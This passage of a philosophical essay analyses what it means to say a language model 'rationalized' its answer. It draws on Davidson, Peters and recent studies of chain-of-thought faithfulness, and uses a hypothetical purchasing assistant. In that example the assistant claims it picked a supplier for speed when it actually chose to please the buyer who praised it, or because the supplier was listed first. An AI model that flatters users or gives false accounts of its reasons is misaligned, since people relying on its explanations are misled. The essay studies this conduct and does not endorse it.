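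The paper also mentions a method in which a model repeatedly writes reasoning together with an action until the action matches what the user did, on the principle that "the more accurate the action, the better the reasoning". It does not use the method, for the practical reason that its users' actions are free-form text. The principle is sensible advice for predicting behaviour, but as a claim about why the user acted, it is the same inference with a stricter test of fit.

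Wenshuo Wang's *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (May 2026) separates the claims that this inference merges. It concerns language models used to explain people's decisions. A model *predicts* decisions if it captures patterns in what people choose, and accuracy on new choices is evidence that it does. It *generates rationales* if it writes coherent and plausible accounts of the choices, which readers and experts can judge. It *explains* a decision only if its account tracks whatever produced or shaped the decision. Success at the first two tasks does not establish the third. For example, one program could guess choices accurately and another could write a persuasive story about each guess, without explaining any of the decisions.

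Wang's worked example is a model that predicts which gambles people accept and mentions loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. A general dislike of risk or attention to the most striking outcome might produce many of the same choices. Researchers could change the point from which people count gains and losses, or use pairs of gambles that separate loss aversion from dislike of risk. They should also ask whether a narrator that had seen only the choices could pass the same test by repeating textbook psychology. They should specify the mechanism beforehand, because a rationale that lists several should not get credit for whichever one later fits the data.

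The last requirement applies to the assistant. Suppose it says that it chose B for its speed, reliability and good reviews, but only the reviews affected the choice. Most of the explanation is then wrong, although a generous reader might count it as confirmed. To test whether speed mattered, the buyer would need a list on which B is slower and everything else, including the reviews, stays the same. A narrator given only the answer B would still cite speed.

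One of Wang's models may faithfully report how it predicted a person's choice and still be wrong about the person, because the model and the person are different systems. When the assistant explains its own choice, however, a faithful report of its process is enough to identify the cause, though not to show that the cause was a reason.

D'Oro would defend a version of this inference, because she holds that the reason that makes most sense of an act is the real one. In her example, Maria could be cycling to work to lose weight or to spare the environment. If Maria belongs to the Green Party, recycles religiously and switches off her appliances at night, D'Oro concludes that the environment is her reason. But D'Oro bases this on everything she knows about Maria, not on the cycling alone, so a reason that fits only one of the assistant's orders wouldn't pass her test. If the buyer looked through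 a hundred orders and found that they followed his compliments from list to list, then by her method the praise would also count as the reason.

Fit is some evidence, because it rules out reasons that would not have favoured the answer even from the model's point of view. The more alternatives a reason excludes, the more seriously one should take it as a candidate.

### "The stated reason did not produce the answer, so the model had no reason"

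If a model's explanation is a post hoc rationalization, it does not follow that its choice has no Davidsonian rationalization, because the model may have had a reason other than the one it stated. In the praise case, "B delivers faster" did not produce the choice. The assistant chose B to please the buyer, and a Davidsonian rationalization would cite that reason. The man who poisoned Charles also had a reason other than the one he gave.

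Someone who thinks that models never act for reasons needs an argument that doesn't start from a model's false explanation of its choice. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) argues that to act for a reason, an agent must stand in some cognitive relation to it, probably one no weaker than belief. It links the operation of motivating reasons to changes in belief, and changes in belief to changes in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Ordinary chatting doesn't change the weights. The paper also considers a less demanding proposal, that a conversation guides the model rationally by directing its attention to some features of the text. According to the paper, a serious problem for this proposal is explaining what would make that kind of attention rational or irrational.

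This argument assumes that the assistant can't gain a belief without a change in its weights. When the buyer mentions that the production line will run out of parts in four days, no weights change, but the remark can change which supplier the assistant orders from, which delays it warns about and what it answers when someone asks for the deadline. If beliefs are states with characteristic causes and effects, a state that lasts only as long as the conversation could be one, since people also hold many beliefs that they forget by the evening.

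*Against Coercion* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion using the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's notion of weak reasons-responsiveness. An agent is weakly reasons-responsive if, in at least some alternative situation, it would recognize a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would act on it. The paper holds that current language models arguably show some responsiveness of this kind. The standard is low, however. In the list case, the assistant takes whichever supplier comes first, but it might still drop B if the file said that B had gone bankrupt. It would then be weakly reasons-responsive, although no reason led it to choose B over C. Meeting the standard suggests that a system can act for reasons, but not that it did so on a given occasion.

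Showing that the stated reason had no effect rules out one possible reason for the choice. If the buyer also ruled out price, praise and reliability, and found that the assistant always chose the first name, however he shuffled the list, he would have a good case that it had no reason to prefer B. The experiments with hints usually stop well before that point.

### "The reason is false or bad, so the model did not act on it"

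A bad reason can still be the operative reason for a choice. The everyday sense of "rationalization" obscures this, because people tend to hear the word as "bad excuse" and infer that a bad reason was not the operative one. If the assistant's file is years out of date and B is now the slowest supplier, "B delivers faster" is false, but it may still be why the assistant chose B. A silly reason can be operative too. The assistant might choose B because B prints its catalogue in colour and the assistant believes that firms with colour catalogues are dependable.

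Davidson's account allows false beliefs to explain actions, and D'Oro, who rejects his causal condition, agrees with him on this point. When her partner explains her trip to Dublin, he is not assessing whether the conference really is there, or whether she should have flown given global warming.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, uses a model's false explanations to draw a conclusion about what the model acted on. In one experiment, a language model tried to make programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to a compiler, the software that turns source code into machine code, and had to state a hypothesis for each choice. Its choices helped 72 per cent of the time, but only 41 per cent of its hypotheses matched the measurements. With one program, it proposed to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from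 slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed from 22.2 per cent.

In a second experiment, the model adjusted the settings used to train a neural network, and the pattern reversed. Its hypotheses matched the measurements 90 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent of its choices helped. Chacón Sartori concludes that in both experiments the model lacked a "basing relation", the link that exists when someone believes or does something because of their grounds for it. He writes that "the articulation is disconnected from the basis of its action".

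The measurements show that the hypothesis about cache misses was wrong about why the program sped up. They cannot show whether the model chose that instruction because it expected fewer cache misses. If it did, it was like Davidson's traveller who boarded the plane for the wrong London, except that the model still got the result it wanted. In the second experiment, the model correctly noticed that training had become unstable and switched on gradient clipping, a common remedy that limits the size of each correction during training. The network's error then rose from 0.77 to 1.17. The model may still have switched on clipping because of the instability, just as a doctor may prescribe a treatment because of a correct diagnosis even if the treatment fails.

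Chacón Sartori has a stronger case when he denies that the model understands what it is doing, because he takes understanding to consist of correct acts that follow from correct explanations, and a false explanation is enough to rule that out. To test whether the explanation and the act were disconnected, one would have to change the diagnosis in its text and see whether the model still chose the same remedy.

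A false reason is stronger evidence that the agent invented it if the agent had access to the truth. Suppose the file lists a delivery time of nine days for supplier B and three for supplier C, and the assistant says it chose B for its speed. It may have misread the file. But if it makes the same mistake on many lists, always in favour of the supplier the buyer has praised, the praise is probably part of the cause.

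### "The computation explains the answer, so no reason does"

The premise of this inference is only about causes, but the conclusion denies that the output has a Davidsonian rationalization. The inference relies on the everyday sense of "rationalization" by assuming that if the computation is what really happened, any talk of reasons must be a story that somebody added later.

Chacón Sartori summarizes Sambrotta (2025) as arguing that language models "follow statistical patterns rather than genuine inferential norms". Following a statistical pattern does not by itself prevent a system from also following a norm, so the "rather than" needs separate support. Sambrotta may have independent grounds for denying that models follow norms.

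Davidson pointed out that one event can have several descriptions. A physical explanation of an act need not compete with an explanation by reasons, because both may describe the same cause.

Suppose an engineer follows the numbers inside the model from the buyer's request to the word "B" and finds that the figure of three days produces a pattern of activity that raises the score for "B". An interpreter might call this pattern the assistant's belief that B is the quickest. If the engineer and the interpreter are describing the same event, the engineer has found the reason that produced the choice and has not replaced it.

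Davidson's point shows that a computation does not exclude a reason, but it gives no evidence that there is one. In the list case, the engineer could produce an equally complete account in which B's position on the list caused the choice. Critics of Davidson, including Jaegwon Kim, also worried that if an event's physical features account for all its effects, it is hard to see what its being a belief contributes. This worry applies to brains as much as to language models, so it cannot justify denying reasons to models alone.

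The fact that a computation produced the answer is not evidence for or against the assistant's explanation, because a computation produces every output of a computer. The details of that computation can be evidence. If the engineer finds that the delivery times never affected the word "B", the assistant's explanation is false under any description.

### "People do it too, so AI explanations are as good as ours"

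*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022) by Uwe Peters discusses what he calls the equal opacity argument. Its defenders start from psychological evidence that people often do not know what determined their decisions and afterwards give reasons that make those decisions look rational. They argue that because we trust human decisions anyway, it would be a double standard to demand a complete and accurate causal account from machines, and that explanations that give reasons should be enough.

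John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that people's mistakes about their own motives are easy to miss because people can "invent post hoc rationalizations". The philosopher Cameron Buckner cited the choice blindness experiments and concluded that "unbiased assessments would score humans similarly to DNNs" (deep neural networks).

The premise is that people engage in post hoc rationalization in the everyday sense. The conclusion is that AI explanations deserve the standing we usually give to people's explanations, but we give theirs that standing because we assume they are mostly true. If the clerk and the assistant both chose B because of the buyer's praise, and both say they chose it because it delivers faster, the clerk's error about himself does not make the assistant's reply more informative. Peters points out that Zerilli and his colleagues say people are "frequently mistaken"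 about their motives and then reject the claim that human decisions are more transparent. People and AI systems could both be frequently wrong, but at very different rates, and none of these experiments compares the rates.

Peters's main reply concerns what happens after someone states a reason. He draws on philosophers who hold that people who ascribe a belief or a reason to themselves are often taking on a commitment as well as describing something. They call this "mindshaping". A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience has told others what to expect of her. If she ignores experience in her next decision, they will criticize her for being inconsistent, so she has a motive to base her later decisions on experience. Peters accepts that this does not change why she rejected the first applicant. But the commitment itself influences her and can make the stated reason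 a real one for her later decisions. Cushman similarly suggests that a made-up reason can guide later acts, though Peters emphasizes what other people expect.

He finds some support in later versions of the choice blindness experiments. When participants chose again between the same photographs, they kept picking the face they had defended rather than the one they had originally chosen. In a 2018 study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people rated a political statement, and the researchers then misled some of them into thinking they had endorsed the opposite view. Many did not notice. Attitudes shifted toward that view, and the shift was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

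This shows that people stand by a *choice* they have defended, which is not quite the same as living up to the *reason* they gave. A participant who praised the wrong face for its smile might keep choosing it because it has become familiar, yet never favour a smile anywhere else. Peters argues that people also live up to their reasons, because others would constantly complain if they routinely didn't, and there are no such constant complaints. This is weaker evidence, because noticing an inconsistency requires seeing several of a person's decisions and remembering the reason given for each. A buyer who looks at one order a month would probably miss it.

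Peters then contrasts people with the explanation systems of the time, which were separate programs that inferred an opaque model's reasons from outside. He imagines a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, using records in which age, ethnicity and criminal history are correlated. The explanation program attributes the system's predictions to age, but they are really based on ethnicity. This explanation will predict some decisions well but remain false until a programmer corrects it, because the explanation program has no influence on the system it describes. Peters adds that giving it such influence would often be self-defeating, because if the simpler program determined which factors counted, the complex one would lose the accuracy that people use it for.

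He claims only that human explanations are sometimes more transparent than those of AI systems. He acknowledges that weakness of will and other failings can prevent people from keeping to their stated reasons, and that AI decisions may still be more accurate or trustworthy overall.

### Whether a language model lives up to its own reasons

A language model looks like a counterexample to Peters's contrast. It produces its choices and explanations with the same network, and the explanation stays in the conversation that the model processes before its next choice. If the assistant has said it chose B for speed, and the buyer then adds a faster supplier, D, the earlier statement can help move the assistant to D. *Against Coercion* asks of a system that responds to other people's reasons, "then why not to its own?"

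There is some evidence that asking a model for reasons affects what it chooses. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) had language models make risky choices with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a full mathematical one. The one-sentence explanation brought most of the conversational models' choices closer to those of an ideally rational agent, while the mathematical explanation often helped less. Both kinds of explanation made Claude Haiku 4.5's choices less like the rational agent's. Models trained to reason at length showed no uniform pattern.

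These results do not show that Peters's mechanism works in models. An explanation that a model writes before its choice is an ordinary chain of thought, and the text of one written afterward comes too late to affect that choice. In Peters's case, the reason someone gives for one decision governs the next one. To test for that, one could have the assistant explain a choice, give it several new lists in the same conversation, and compare its choices with those it makes when the explanation has been deleted.

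Even if the assistant kept to its stated reasons in such a test, the effect would end with the conversation unless something stored the text. A buyer in the next office would deal with an assistant that had never committed itself to speed, whereas the clerk's colleagues can hold him to what he said last month. The assistant might also keep to a reason it never gave. If somebody inserted into its earlier reply that it chose B for its green packaging, it might start to favour green packaging. This may not disqualify it, since participants in the choice blindness experiments also stood by choices that someone else had attributed to them.

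A language model may well refute the general claim that an explanation cannot influence the system it explains, though Peters made that claim only about the systems of his day. This does not rescue the equal opacity argument, because a reason that begins to guide the assistant after it has given the explanation is still not the reason for the choice it was explaining. Peters also warns that people trust reasons partly because they expect whoever gives a reason to live up to it. The assistant may meet a buyer's expectation of this for the rest of the conversation but not in a new one.

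The comparison with humans does show that it would be unfair to reject an AI explanation merely for being incomplete, since no person could give a complete one. Wang draws a more cautious conclusion from a similar argument from parity. Psychologists treat people's accounts of their own decisions as data that need checking, so the fact that people rationalize is a reason to check the models too.

### What "faithful" leaves out

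The terms "faithful" and "unfaithful" already separate explanations that report what produced an answer from those that do not, so researchers who work on chains of thought could object that they don't need to distinguish the two meanings of "rationalization". The terms settle part of the matter and avoid the dispute over whether models have reasons, but they cover causes of every kind, not only reasons. Mirtaheri and Belkin, for example, write of chains of thought that fail to reflect "the actual factors driving their answers", and a factor can be a delivery time, a compliment or a place on a list.

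"B delivers faster" is therefore unfaithful in both the praise case and the list case, although the assistant acted for a reason only in the praise case. The buyer needs to know which case he is in, because the remedies differ. If the assistant wants to please him, he can tell it that on-time parts would please him most, and it should start choosing by speed. If it picks whichever option is listed first, telling it this may do nothing, and he will have to shuffle the list.

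The difference does not matter for some purposes. An engineer who only wants to know whether a chain of thought will reveal the influence of a hint needs to ask only whether it is faithful. The same is true of anyone convinced that models have no reasons, since Davidson's question of whether the cause was also a reason does not apply. Those who do ask that question still need the research on faithfulness, because a consideration that had no effect on the answer cannot have been the model's reason for it.

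### Four claims in place of one

The sentence "the model rationalized its answer" could mean any of the claims in the table. Each claim needs different evidence. The second implies the first, but otherwise none follows from another without further assumptions.

| Clearer claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave a reason that supports its answer. | Readers can see that the reason would count in favour of the answer if it were true. Nobody needs to experiment on the model. | Whether the reason is true, and whether it had any effect |
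| The model gave its answer for the reason it stated. | The answer changes when the stated consideration changes and other influences stay the same. Rewording the consideration makes no difference. The model's other behaviour gives grounds for crediting it with the relevant want and belief. | Whether the reason was a good one |
| The model stated a reason that did not produce its answer. | Changing or removing the stated consideration leaves the answer the same, and researchers can identify something else that produced it. | Whether the model had another reason or none |
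| The model settled on its answer before it wrote its reasons. | Researchers can predict the answer from the model's internal activity before the text begins, and can change the answer by altering that activity. The answer also survives changes to the written reasons. | Whether the reasons it then wrote are the ones that settled the answer |
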